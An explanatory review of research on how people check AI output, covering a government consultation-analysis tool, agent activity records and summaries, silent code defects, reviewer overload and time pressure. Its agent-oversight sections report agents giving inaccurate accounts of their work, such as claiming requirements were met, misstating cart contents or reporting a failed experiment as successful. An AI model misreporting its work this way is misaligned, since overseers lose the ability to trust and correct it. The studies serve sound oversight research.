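Reviewers in the Scottish and DWP tests saw Consult's answer before they gave their own. A reviewer who is unsure may leave a tick they wouldn't have made themselves, so the 73% figure for unchanged answers may overstate how often reviewers working independently would have agreed with Consult.

The Incubator compares Consult with human performance by noting that pairs of DWP reviewers gave identical answers only 65% of the time. But both reviewers in each pair had started from Consult's answer. If two reviewers each corrected a different 25% of Consult's answers, each would agree with Consult 75% of the time but with each other only 50% of the time. Consult would look more reliable than the reviewers even if every correction was right and Consult had got half of the answers wrong.

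To avoid this problem, the Department for Transport also ran blind tests, in which people analysed the answers without seeing the AI's work. The tool did noticeably worse in these tests.

| Measure | People worked independently | People started from the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the AI also found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 score for assigning answers to themes | 0.75 | 0.93 |

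Part of the gap may have other causes, since the two kinds of test used mostly different questions and the department improved the tool during the pilots. A comparison within one consultation, on transport strategy, is somewhat more like for like. For three questions that researchers had coded independently, the tool found 64% to 82% of the themes. Across the 19 questions where officials began with the AI's list, the figure was 84%.

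The department also measured how well people agreed with each other, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for complete agreement. On one transport-strategy question, kappa was 0.77 between two researchers but only 0.60 between the tool and independent human coding. On a question put to residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine, where researchers corrected the tool's assignments, kappa was 0.92 between the tool and the researchers, and 0.75 between people. Each comparison used only 50 answers. On eight other questions, agreement between the tool and crowd workers who had coded the answers independently was slightly higher than agreement among the workers. Starting from the AI's answer therefore seems to inflate agreement, but the tool can also match some human coders who work independently.

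This makes the results of the driving-test consultation hard to interpret. Officials there added no main themes to the AI's lists for six questions. The lists may have been complete, as the department's improvements to the tool would suggest, or the officials may have accepted them too readily. A list written by people who hadn't seen the AI's would have helped show which.

### How the government calculated the savings

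The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50–70% of the total cost of a medium-sized consultation, which it defines as about 15,000 responses and a million words. Such a consultation costs £80,000–100,000, so the saving would be £40,000–70,000. Over the department's 55 or so consultations a year, that would come to £2.2–3.9 million, close to its published range of £1.5–4 million. The remaining costs include human review, designing the survey, managing the project and writing the report.

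The department estimated the 50–70% figure from rough survey costs, feedback from researchers who had sorted responses by hand, and estimates of the time and money needed to use the tool. It didn't time people doing the same work without AI.

The department's estimate of 15,000 hours saved so far depends even more on how long the analysis would have taken without the tool. It works out to 4.5 minutes for each of 200,000 answers, although the average answer is about 40 words long and takes ten seconds to read. Manual analysis also involves drawing up themes and settling disagreements, so 4.5 minutes may be right. But the department compares the tool with a rigorous human analysis of every answer, and acknowledges that officials sometimes analyse only a sample in large consultations. Where they would have used a sample, the tool provides fuller coverage but saves fewer hours.

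If the estimate of 15,000 hours for sorting by hand is right, officials could check every assignment and still save most of that time. At the DWP's median of 19 seconds per check, 200,000 checks would take about 1,060 hours, or 7% of the estimate. But if people could sort each answer by hand in 40 seconds, the whole job would take only 2,200 hours without AI, and checking every assignment would take almost half that time.

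The only other figure for unaided time is even higher. The Incubator stated, in a text Adam Sobieski reposted on a mailing list, that about 25 analysts need three months to handle 30,000 responses. Assuming 60 working days of 7.5 hours, that is about 22 minutes per response. This figure includes writing the report, and one response may answer many questions, so it doesn't contradict the 4.5 minutes and can't serve as a baseline for checking a single answer.

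The government says that manual analysis takes officials 75,000 days a year and costs £20 million, and that Consult could save all of those days, which would require checking to take no time. The two figures imply a staff cost of about £267 a day, so the 22 hours of checking for the Water Commission would cost nearly £800, more than three times the £240 spent on running the AI. A 264-hour check would cost about £9,400, still far less than the £100,000 that some consultations cost to analyse by hand, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult* page. According to the same page, Consult is 400 times cheaper than existing methods. At that rate, a £100,000 job would cost £250, which would pay for less than a day of an official's time.

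In September 2026, the Incubator was testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and planned a wider release in 2027. *Consult*, an official description of the tool from the Incubator's parent department, DSIT, presents it as an initial stage, after which analysts still have to examine the responses in depth rather than only check the tool's output.

Local councils have reported even larger savings. The housing ministry's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG, 2026) describes PlanAI, a tool that summarises comments on plans for new development. Planners in Greater Cambridge and the University of Liverpool ran the first trial, in which analysis time fell from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Five more planning authorities then tried it, with gains of around 90%.

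The ministry warns that these figures cover only one part of the process. Some authorities took two to three weeks to remove personal details, format the data and rerun the tool until the output was usable. Planning officers also have to check the results. In Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 people, the tool linked some comments to the wrong policies. The ministry doesn't say whether the 16 minutes or the 90% include any checking. The two to three weeks are presumably elapsed time, so they can't be added directly to the 16 minutes, but even three full days of preparation would cancel the saving in the first trial.

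### Using groups to choose what to read

Grouping can help people decide where to start, even when they have to read individual items. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CST*, studied this for moderators of online discussions, who don't have time to read every message. Their software gives each message a risk score and groups messages about the same point. It then selects the riskiest message from each group in turn, up to a limit on how many the moderator will read.

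In one example, a discussion contains two messages telling someone to leave a team and a third mocking the person's accent. A moderator who reads only the two riskiest messages sees the same attack twice. Selecting messages from different groups replaces one of those two messages with the insult about the accent. With the same number of messages to read, this method increased the share of all harmful messages found by up to 3.3 percentage points compared with selecting by risk alone.

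Wang and colleagues also timed reviewers and found that they needed at least 27.3% less time with the grouped messages than with a reference display. With the grouped messages, at least 94.7% of their decisions were correct, and they could find the original message in the discussion at least 97.3% of the time. Reviewers need that context because a reply such as "I agree" can support either an attack or an objection to the attack. But the time and accuracy results cover only messages that the software had selected.

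The Scottish results suggest another use for groups, because mistakes were concentrated in a few of them. On one question, Consult made 960 assignments to ten themes, and reviewers removed 148 of them. One theme accounted for 318 of the assignments and 84 of the removals. A reviewer who checked only that theme would have done a third of the work and found 57% of the wrongly included answers. To find out which theme to check, they could first read a few answers from each.

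Omissions are harder to find this way. On the same question, reviewers added 216 missing themes, including 70 additions to one theme. Reading the answers already in that group wouldn't have revealed any of the 70. Reviewers have to read the answers outside the group, most of which will be correctly excluded.

### When grouping can replace reading

Whether officials need to read every response depends on how they will use the result. If they only want to know which concerns are common, many sorting errors make no difference. After reviewers corrected the DWP assignments, the main themes moved by an average of half a place in the rankings, and only 4 of 140 moved more than two places.

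Corrections can still change a close ranking. On the Scottish question with 960 assignments, Consult ranked one theme first with 318 mentions and another second with 277. After the corrections, the second theme led by 329 to 250. Makinson and colleagues accurately count this as a movement of one place, but an official who relied on Consult's uncorrected groups would have named the wrong concern as the most common.

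Officials can often detect such errors without reading everything if they sample answers both inside and outside a group. Suppose the AI puts 1,000 out of 5,000 answers under a heading. A reviewer reads 100 of these and finds that 10 don't belong, then reads 100 of the other 4,000 and finds 3 that do. The reviewer can then estimate that the AI grouped 900 answers correctly and missed 120, so 1,020 belong under the heading. At 19 seconds each, the 200 checks take about an hour, compared with 26 hours for all 5,000. The estimate is rough, because finding 3 missed answers in a sample of 100 means there could be anywhere from about 25 to 340 among the 4,000. If that range could change the ranking, the reviewer has to read more.

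*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) used a similar shortcut. An AI sorted 1,414 student comments into seven themes, and a researcher independently labelled a random 200 of them. The two agreed on 95.9% of the 1,400 yes-or-no decisions (seven per comment). That leaves about 57 disagreements, so up to 57 of the 200 comments could contain one. This may be accurate enough to describe what students liked about a course, but not to act on each student's comment.

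Grouping can't replace reading when a single item may matter on its own. A consultation response may point out a legal problem that nobody else has noticed, and one threatening message may require a moderator to act. Grouping may help the reviewer find such an item sooner, but the reviewer still has to read the rest to know there isn't another.

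## Whether reviewers read the summary or the record behind it

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, opening pages and running code, and chooses each step itself. When it finishes, the user usually gets a final answer, a summary of how the agent reached it, and an activity record that lists the steps and sources, often with screenshots. As with sorted consultation responses, the user has to decide how much of the underlying record to check.

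Activity records quickly become too long to read. For *Atlas* (2026), Suh, Zhang and colleagues had an agent investigate 28 research questions. It worked on each for 84 minutes on average and returned about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings.

A summary takes a minute or two to read, but the agent usually writes it and can repeat its mistakes in it. *HANSEL* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports finding a product meeting all the user's conditions, when it had failed to apply the right filters and missed a suitable product. The summary looks fine, so the user can discover the mistake only by checking what the agent did. A record detailed enough to show the missing filter also lists all the steps that went well, and most tools for viewing such records are for developers looking for bugs.

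### Wrong answers about an aquarium

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of this problem that Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran at Microsoft Research. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its activity record contains the plan, a description of each action, short summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

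In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. They could change the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Even so, ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

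Other research also distinguishes noticing a problem from being able to fix it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The choice of method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them.

Participants found the record wordy and repetitive. Four focused on the final result, and four investigated further only when something in the result looked wrong, so they could miss an estimate that looked plausible. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

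Reading the record didn't always help either. In the pizza task, one participant read that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. The agent writes the descriptions in a record, so they can be as wrong as its summary. The live browser page, or a screenshot of it, is better evidence.

The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so ten out of twelve isn't a general failure rate. Nobody did the same tasks without AI for comparison.

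### Three ways to shorten the record

For the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, each with a ticked or empty box. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family didn't want to bring guests.

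Participants judged three finished answers with each kind of summary. Two of the three were wrong. The full activity record was always available.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time, all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 52% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 65% | 8.7 min |

The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each summary came with its own set of tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. The times include thinking aloud and typing an explanation.

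Six participants who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this impression because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent carried out each one properly.

The specification focused participants on what the answer had to satisfy, but some lost track of how the agent had reached it. They went back to the full record eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. Participants therefore spent some of the extra time reading the record that the specification was supposed to replace. On average, they liked the full record least of the four displays but ranked it best for checking an answer.

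### Faster checking, but no more errors caught

The researchers then combined the two in a new interface, which showed the full record beside a list of requirements and assumptions. Clicking an item on the list took the reader to the relevant passage or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could check anything in a browser.

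The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = correction × (average with new interface − average with ordinary record) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here combines the spread in both conditions. The correction, slightly below 1, offsets the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the ratio. For example, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record, with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing −41 by 62 gives −0.67, and multiplying by the correction of 0.97 gives −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

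| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when an error was caught | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants made 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the old interface and 37 with the new one. Based on the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface and missed the other 11. The two additional correct judgements came from right answers that participants no longer rejected by mistake. The new interface may have helped people find errors sooner, but it did not help them find more errors.

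With so few participants, none of these effects is estimated precisely. The interval for the time taken to catch an error includes zero, so the data are compatible with no improvement in speed. That comparison also leaves out the errors people missed, so it may compare different people and different errors. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero and is based on 22 missed errors.

The tie at 13 also does not prove that the interface makes no difference to accuracy. Even if all the judgements were independent, the data would be compatible with a true difference of about 28 percentage points in either direction. Reliably detecting an effect as small as 0.18 would take roughly 480 independent judgements with each interface.

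The green ticks beside the requirements may partly explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers added them by hand, following the agent's account without testing it, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Twenty participants answered multiple-choice questions about coding agents' activity records faster and more accurately with a visual display than with the agents' ordinary text output. But participants who are asked where an error occurred, or what caused it, already know that there is one. Participants in the Microsoft study had to decide whether anything was wrong, which is closer to what reviewers do.

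### How researchers review long runs

Before testing their own interface, Suh and colleagues asked 14 researchers how they normally review an agent's work. Thirteen said they skimmed the output and prioritised what looked important, and twelve asked the agent follow-up questions. Only two read everything from beginning to end. Seven said there was too much to review completely.

Skimming is sensible when there are 170 items, but it can easily miss a small error with large consequences. In separate interviews with twelve researchers, one said they had discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another said that a single wrong condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment, and that they caught it only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious.

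Understanding the output also takes time. One interviewee, whose agents typically ran for 5 to 30 minutes, spent 30 to 60 minutes making sense of the results. Others spent more than two hours on runs that could last 19 hours or longer. These figures don't show whether the agents saved time, because nobody measured how long the same research would have taken by hand.

Atlas, the interface the team built, shows the agent's decisions as a branching tree, including the directions the agent postponed or rejected. Each decision links to the related papers and experiments. The 14 researchers each reviewed one run in Atlas and another in a standard chat window with a file viewer. They had about 20 minutes per run, which would have left seven seconds per item if they had tried to open everything.

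Thirteen of the 14 participants reported a lower workload with Atlas, and the median score fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. All 14 preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why. The chat window contained the same rejected directions, but participants had trouble finding them in the running text.

The comparison doesn't show that Atlas makes review faster or more accurate, because both interfaces had the same time limit and the researchers asked participants for their opinions without testing whether they found more errors. In the Microsoft study, people felt more confident in their judgements without catching more mistakes, so a favourable opinion of an interface is weak evidence that it improves checking.

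Six participants later used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had understood from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. This is a single case, but the summary alone would have given the participant no reason to doubt the experiment.

### Checking without detecting

Even people who look behind the summary may not find the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave each of 36 participants six short programming tasks and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied automatic tests in two, and passed those tests despite containing a defect in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

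Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

According to the activity logs, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases. These checks helped only if they could expose the particular defect. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

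| What happened in the 43 unresolved cases | Cases |
|---|---|
| No check aimed at a specific requirement | 29 |
| Checked a requirement unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses. Unlike the earlier eye-tracking study of falsely labelled code, this one recorded who found the faults. Overall, participants who fixed a defect made fewer fixations per minute than those who didn't (147 against 167). But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and left the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the task they got right. Eye movements therefore didn't reliably show whether someone would catch the error.

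Time was a better indicator. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 where they missed it, though part of that gap is time spent repairing the code. They also weren't typing for 62% of the time in tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% in the others. They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses, but it's impossible to tell from a log whether they were distracted instead.

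On these averages, the break-even point is only about five minutes lost per missed defect. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed in difficulty.

After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had performed, and they then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They didn't check more often, doing extra checks in about 91% of cases in both rounds, but more of the second-round checks addressed the task's requirements. Practice may account for some of the improvement. A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people.

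### What developers read instead of the record

Professional developers also tend to rely on something shorter than the full record. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked. Afterwards, many relied on the agent's plan, test results or a quick look at a summary of the changes.

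Each of these misses different problems. An agent writes its plan before doing the work, so the plan can't show where the agent later departed from it. Test results can't reveal defects that the tests don't check for, as the silent defects show. A developer who compares the agent's stated reasons with its changes may notice a contradiction, but not a mistake that appears in both.

How closely the developers read the code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line of serious production code, because colleagues might need to know exactly how it worked before making their own decisions. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Participants mostly gave agents small tasks, so a quick look may often have been enough.

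Developers also said in the interviews that when they asked an agent to fix a mistake, it sometimes changed other parts of the code, so they felt they had to review everything again. These repeat reviews are easy to overlook when estimating checking time. If one review takes 10 minutes and the agent needs two rounds of corrections, checking takes 30 minutes. Showing which lines have changed can shorten the later reviews, but a small change in one place can still affect code elsewhere.

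### Summaries used as filters

A summary can also determine whether anyone opens the original. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, an account of their review of research on how food systems become more sustainable. They collected 280 papers and had AI models summarize each in about 300 words.

Two researchers used the summaries and the papers' own abstracts to decide how much to read. They read no further if a paper seemed only loosely related to the project, and skimmed the introduction, methods and conclusion if it looked relevant. They read a paper in full if it turned out to be a key source or if the AI's summary had several errors.

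Reading only the summaries is attractive because it saves time. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read 280 summaries in about six hours. Reading all the papers would take about 156 hours if they average 8,000 words.

But omissions are hard to notice, as with grouped responses. If a summary leaves out the one finding that matters, the researcher puts the paper aside and never sees what was missing. The abstract offers some protection, though Lahlou and colleagues note that abstracts in the social sciences often describe the problem and methods but not the results.

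The researchers also compared the 31 papers they considered most relevant with the 31 chosen by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Only six papers appeared on both lists. Two random selections of 31 from 280 would share 3.4 papers on average, so Claude did little better than chance at predicting the researchers' choices. Claude wasn't necessarily wrong about the other 25, because the two researchers didn't agree closely with each other either, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 across all 280 papers. The comparison tests Claude's ratings rather than the summaries, so it can't show how many useful papers the researchers left unread because of a poor summary.

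Reading some of the rejected papers in full would help answer that, but a small sample gives only limited reassurance. Suppose a researcher rejects 200 papers, reads 20 of them at random and finds nothing useful. At 95% confidence, there could still be as many as 26 useful papers among the 200. The team found that the best way to check the summaries was to compare concrete details, such as sample sizes or the number of interviews, with the paper.

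Claude drafted a 1,500-word review from 31 papers that the researchers had chosen. The draft read well but left out 11 of the papers. Comparing its references with the list would reveal the omissions in minutes, but repairing them took one researcher eight hours, which the team says was longer than drafting a review from existing notes would normally take.

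## How length, volume and time pressure change review

Reviewers can run short of time because an item is long, many items are waiting or they face a deadline. People call all three time pressure, but a remedy for one may not help with another. Splitting a long report into chapters makes each part easier to check, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has forty reports to check by Friday.

### Longer items

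The best evidence on length comes from code review, in which developers check a colleague's change before it becomes part of the program. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research on human-written code in which the share of useful review comments fell as a change involved more files. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites several studies that found review less effective on larger changes. It also quotes a developer who said that beyond 50 lines "my brain doesn't have the capacity to do a good code review".

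*Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that large pull requests were vulnerable to latent bugs, defects that stay in the code unnoticed, but that very small ones weren't the safest. This may be because a reviewer who sees only a fragment lacks the context to judge it. Mid-sized changes may work best, though the paper advises against a universal target such as ten files.

It is less clear how much extra time reviewers spend on longer items. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) lists conflicting results: some researchers found that shorter pull requests get faster reviews, but a study of 97,463 pull requests couldn't establish that longer ones take longer. In *An Empirical Study on the Amount of Changes Required for Merge Request* (2025), review duration was only loosely related to how much code developers changed during the review, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.48 in four projects. These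 durations can include days when nobody was looking at the code, so they are a poor measure of reading time.

Review work can also grow faster than the page count. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of patent examiners, who compare each claim in an application with each earlier document it cites. Five claims and eight documents require 40 comparisons, and ten times as many of each require 4,000.

An AI can also make a draft longer without adding anything to check. At 240 words a minute, 600 words of padding take two and a half minutes to read. Padding should also let more errors through, by Lijo's formulas. Suppose it doubles the time needed to find an error, from 5 minutes to 10. With an error rate of 10% and the same costs as before, the best checking time rises from 12.3 minutes to 17.7, but the reviewer still checks each page less thoroughly, and the share of drafts with an escaped error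 doubles from 0.85% to 1.7%.

The result is different if the draft is twice as long because it has twice as much content. It is then about twice as likely to contain an error, which justifies twice the checking time, so the reviewer can check each page as thoroughly as before. These are calculations rather than measurements. A reviewer who can go straight to the nine figures in a brief may lose little time to padding.

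### When drafts arrive faster than reviewers can check them

Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for checking and needs 12 minutes per draft, which is enough for 30 drafts. If the AI produces 40 a day, the reviewer falls behind by ten. The general rule, as long as there is a backlog, is:

backlog tomorrow = backlog today + new work − review capacity

After 20 working days, 200 drafts are waiting. The reviewer clears 30 a day, so a new draft waits almost seven working days for review.

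The reviewer could avoid the backlog by spending 9 minutes on each draft, or by checking 30 drafts and approving the other 10 unread. The table compares these options at an error rate of 10%, using Lijo's formula for the chance of finding an error, with k set to 5 minutes.

| Response | Time per draft | Wait after 20 days | Errors caught | Escaped errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the backlog grow | 12 min | 6.7 days | 91% | 0.3 |
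| Check every draft faster | 9 min | none | 83% | 0.7 |
| Approve ten drafts unread | 12 min or none | none | 68% | 1.3 |

Checking every draft quickly catches more errors than checking some thoroughly and leaving the rest unread, because the first minutes of a check find the most. This can change if each check takes time to set up. At 80 drafts a day, the reviewer has 4.5 minutes for each. If opening the filings takes 4 of those minutes, checking all 80 quickly catches only about 10% of the errors, while checking 30 thoroughly and leaving the other 50 unread catches about 30%.

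A manager may not notice the decline, because the log contains only the errors that reviewers catch. With no set-up time, a reviewer with 40 drafts a day catches 3.3 of 4 errors, and a reviewer with 80 catches 4.7 of 8. The log therefore contains more errors at 80 drafts than at 40, although about five times as many escape.

### Whether overload makes review nominal

*Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes nominal, a check in name only, once the load on reviewers persistently exceeds their capacity. The load is the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. If it grows by a fixed percentage every year, extra reviewers only postpone the problem:

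years gained = ln(factor by which capacity rises) / ln(1 + yearly growth of load)

At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers gains 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load gains only 11.4.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the load continuing to grow. The paper cites an analysis of more than two million preprints, in which researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%. It also reports that patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. Both figures show that volume can jump, but neither shows steady compound growth. The paper calls the capacity limit an uncalibrated hypothesis.

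The argument also assumes that anyone can submit material, as they can to patent offices, courts and scientific journals. An office that has AI write its own reports can ask for fewer. *Flow-by-Flow* excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff for this reason, and it excludes work that a machine can check. The argument therefore doesn't cover most offices where an AI drafts and an employee checks, though a manager can create the same overload by setting targets that reviewers can't meet. Open institutions can sometimes limit volume too. In 2026, arXiv, an archive where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month.

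Overload doesn't make review nominal straight away, either. In the table above, giving the reviewer a third more work than they can handle reduces the share of errors caught from 91% to 83%. Similarly, when a promotion leaves patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they still review applications, but they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* also cites research linking code reviewers' workload to the quality of their reviews. An institution can protect quality by limiting reviewers' hours and letting submissions wait, which is part of what *Flow-by-Flow* proposes.

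Sampling can sometimes replace full review. The 352 clean audits in Lijo's example are enough whether the AI writes a thousand drafts or a hundred thousand. But *Flow-by-Flow* is mainly about work where one wrong decision can do serious harm.

### Deadlines on each decision

A deadline on each decision prevents a backlog by forcing the reviewer to finish. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of time pressure on 316 people. Participants spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time and a second-best or wrong one otherwise. The best answer scored 1 and the second-best 0.5. Some participants saw a 60-second countdown on each puzzle but could continue after it ran out.

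| Help from the AI | Time per puzzle, without → with timer | Average score | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 s | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Advice shown at the start | 76 → 41 s | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 79 → 55 s | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

People who saw the AI's advice at the start relied on it much more when they were timed. Their scores hardly fell, because most of the advice was good, whereas people without AI did much worse when timed. With advice at the start, hurrying saved 35 seconds per puzzle and lost 0.03 points, so it was worthwhile if making up for a lost point took less than about 19 minutes. Without AI, the limit was under 5 minutes. The 19-minute figure is very rough, because a difference of 0.03 points could be due to chance.

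In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. When they saw the advice at the start, they followed 56% of the bad recommendations with the timer and 51% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Participants who had got used to hurrying tended to keep hurrying after the timer disappeared, which may have hidden part of the effect.

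Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's advice seems to matter. Reliance on bad advice rose less when people had to answer first, though this took them 14 seconds longer per puzzle under the timer. Swaroop and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who had less time to reconsider their own answer usually relied on the AI less. Hurried people may keep whichever answer they start with.

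Experts also rely more on AI when they are hurried. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers scored how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate, from 0 for no movement to 1 for adopting it. An expert who said 20% alone and 30% after seeing the AI's 40% would score 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

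Greater reliance did not lead experts to abandon correct judgements more often. Bad advice had this effect in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. Across all the images, experts using AI under the countdown were off by 12.2 points, compared with 13.6 for experts working without AI or a countdown. Practice may explain part of that gap, since the AI round always came second.

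In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher limited how long 129 people could look at two faces before deciding whether they belonged to the same person. Participants then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer. They switched in 17.7% of cases after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. Their first answers were worse after a short look, which gave them more reason to switch, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that they trusted the system more.

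With the system's help, participants were right 77.6% of the time when they had two seconds to view each case and 79.8% when they had ten. They would have been right 92.3% of the time if they had accepted every verdict, so their review made the results worse even without much time pressure. Hua and colleagues found no significant increase in the number of system errors people accepted under pressure, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase.

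People given a deadline for a whole task can choose which parts to rush. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. They estimated that AI saved the one-hour group 45% of the steps they would have needed without it, and the four-hour group 31%. Developers with less time also reused the AI's output more directly, and those who left more to the AI generally understood their finished code less well.

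But people don't always use extra time to question the AI. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of documents and write an essay giving a reasoned decision in 10 or 30 minutes. Having a chatbot from the start improved the essays written in 10 minutes but worsened those written in 30. The longer deadline greatly helped people who began on their own, but barely helped those who had the chatbot from the start. This was a writing task, so it is only indirect evidence about review, but a longer deadline may help little if the reviewer has already settled on the AI's answer.

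### When errors are rare

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to this, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

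A person may miss a rare target because they can't tell it from its surroundings, or because they want more evidence before reporting it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, separated these explanations by pooling 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People demanded much more evidence when targets were rare (Hedges' g = 1.8), but their ability to tell targets from the surroundings did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

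The effect was stronger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI drafts seldom get such feedback, so they may be less affected than people in laboratories. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead start counting borderline cases as targets. A reviewer who did this would waste time changing passages that were already right.

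The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only mixing in short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, but it also increased false alarms.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports a field experiment with a similar remedy. People labelled images of blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous, and received feedback on other images mixed in with them. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. Yin and colleagues suggest paying reviewers to find planted errors, which might therefore also help by making errors seem more common.

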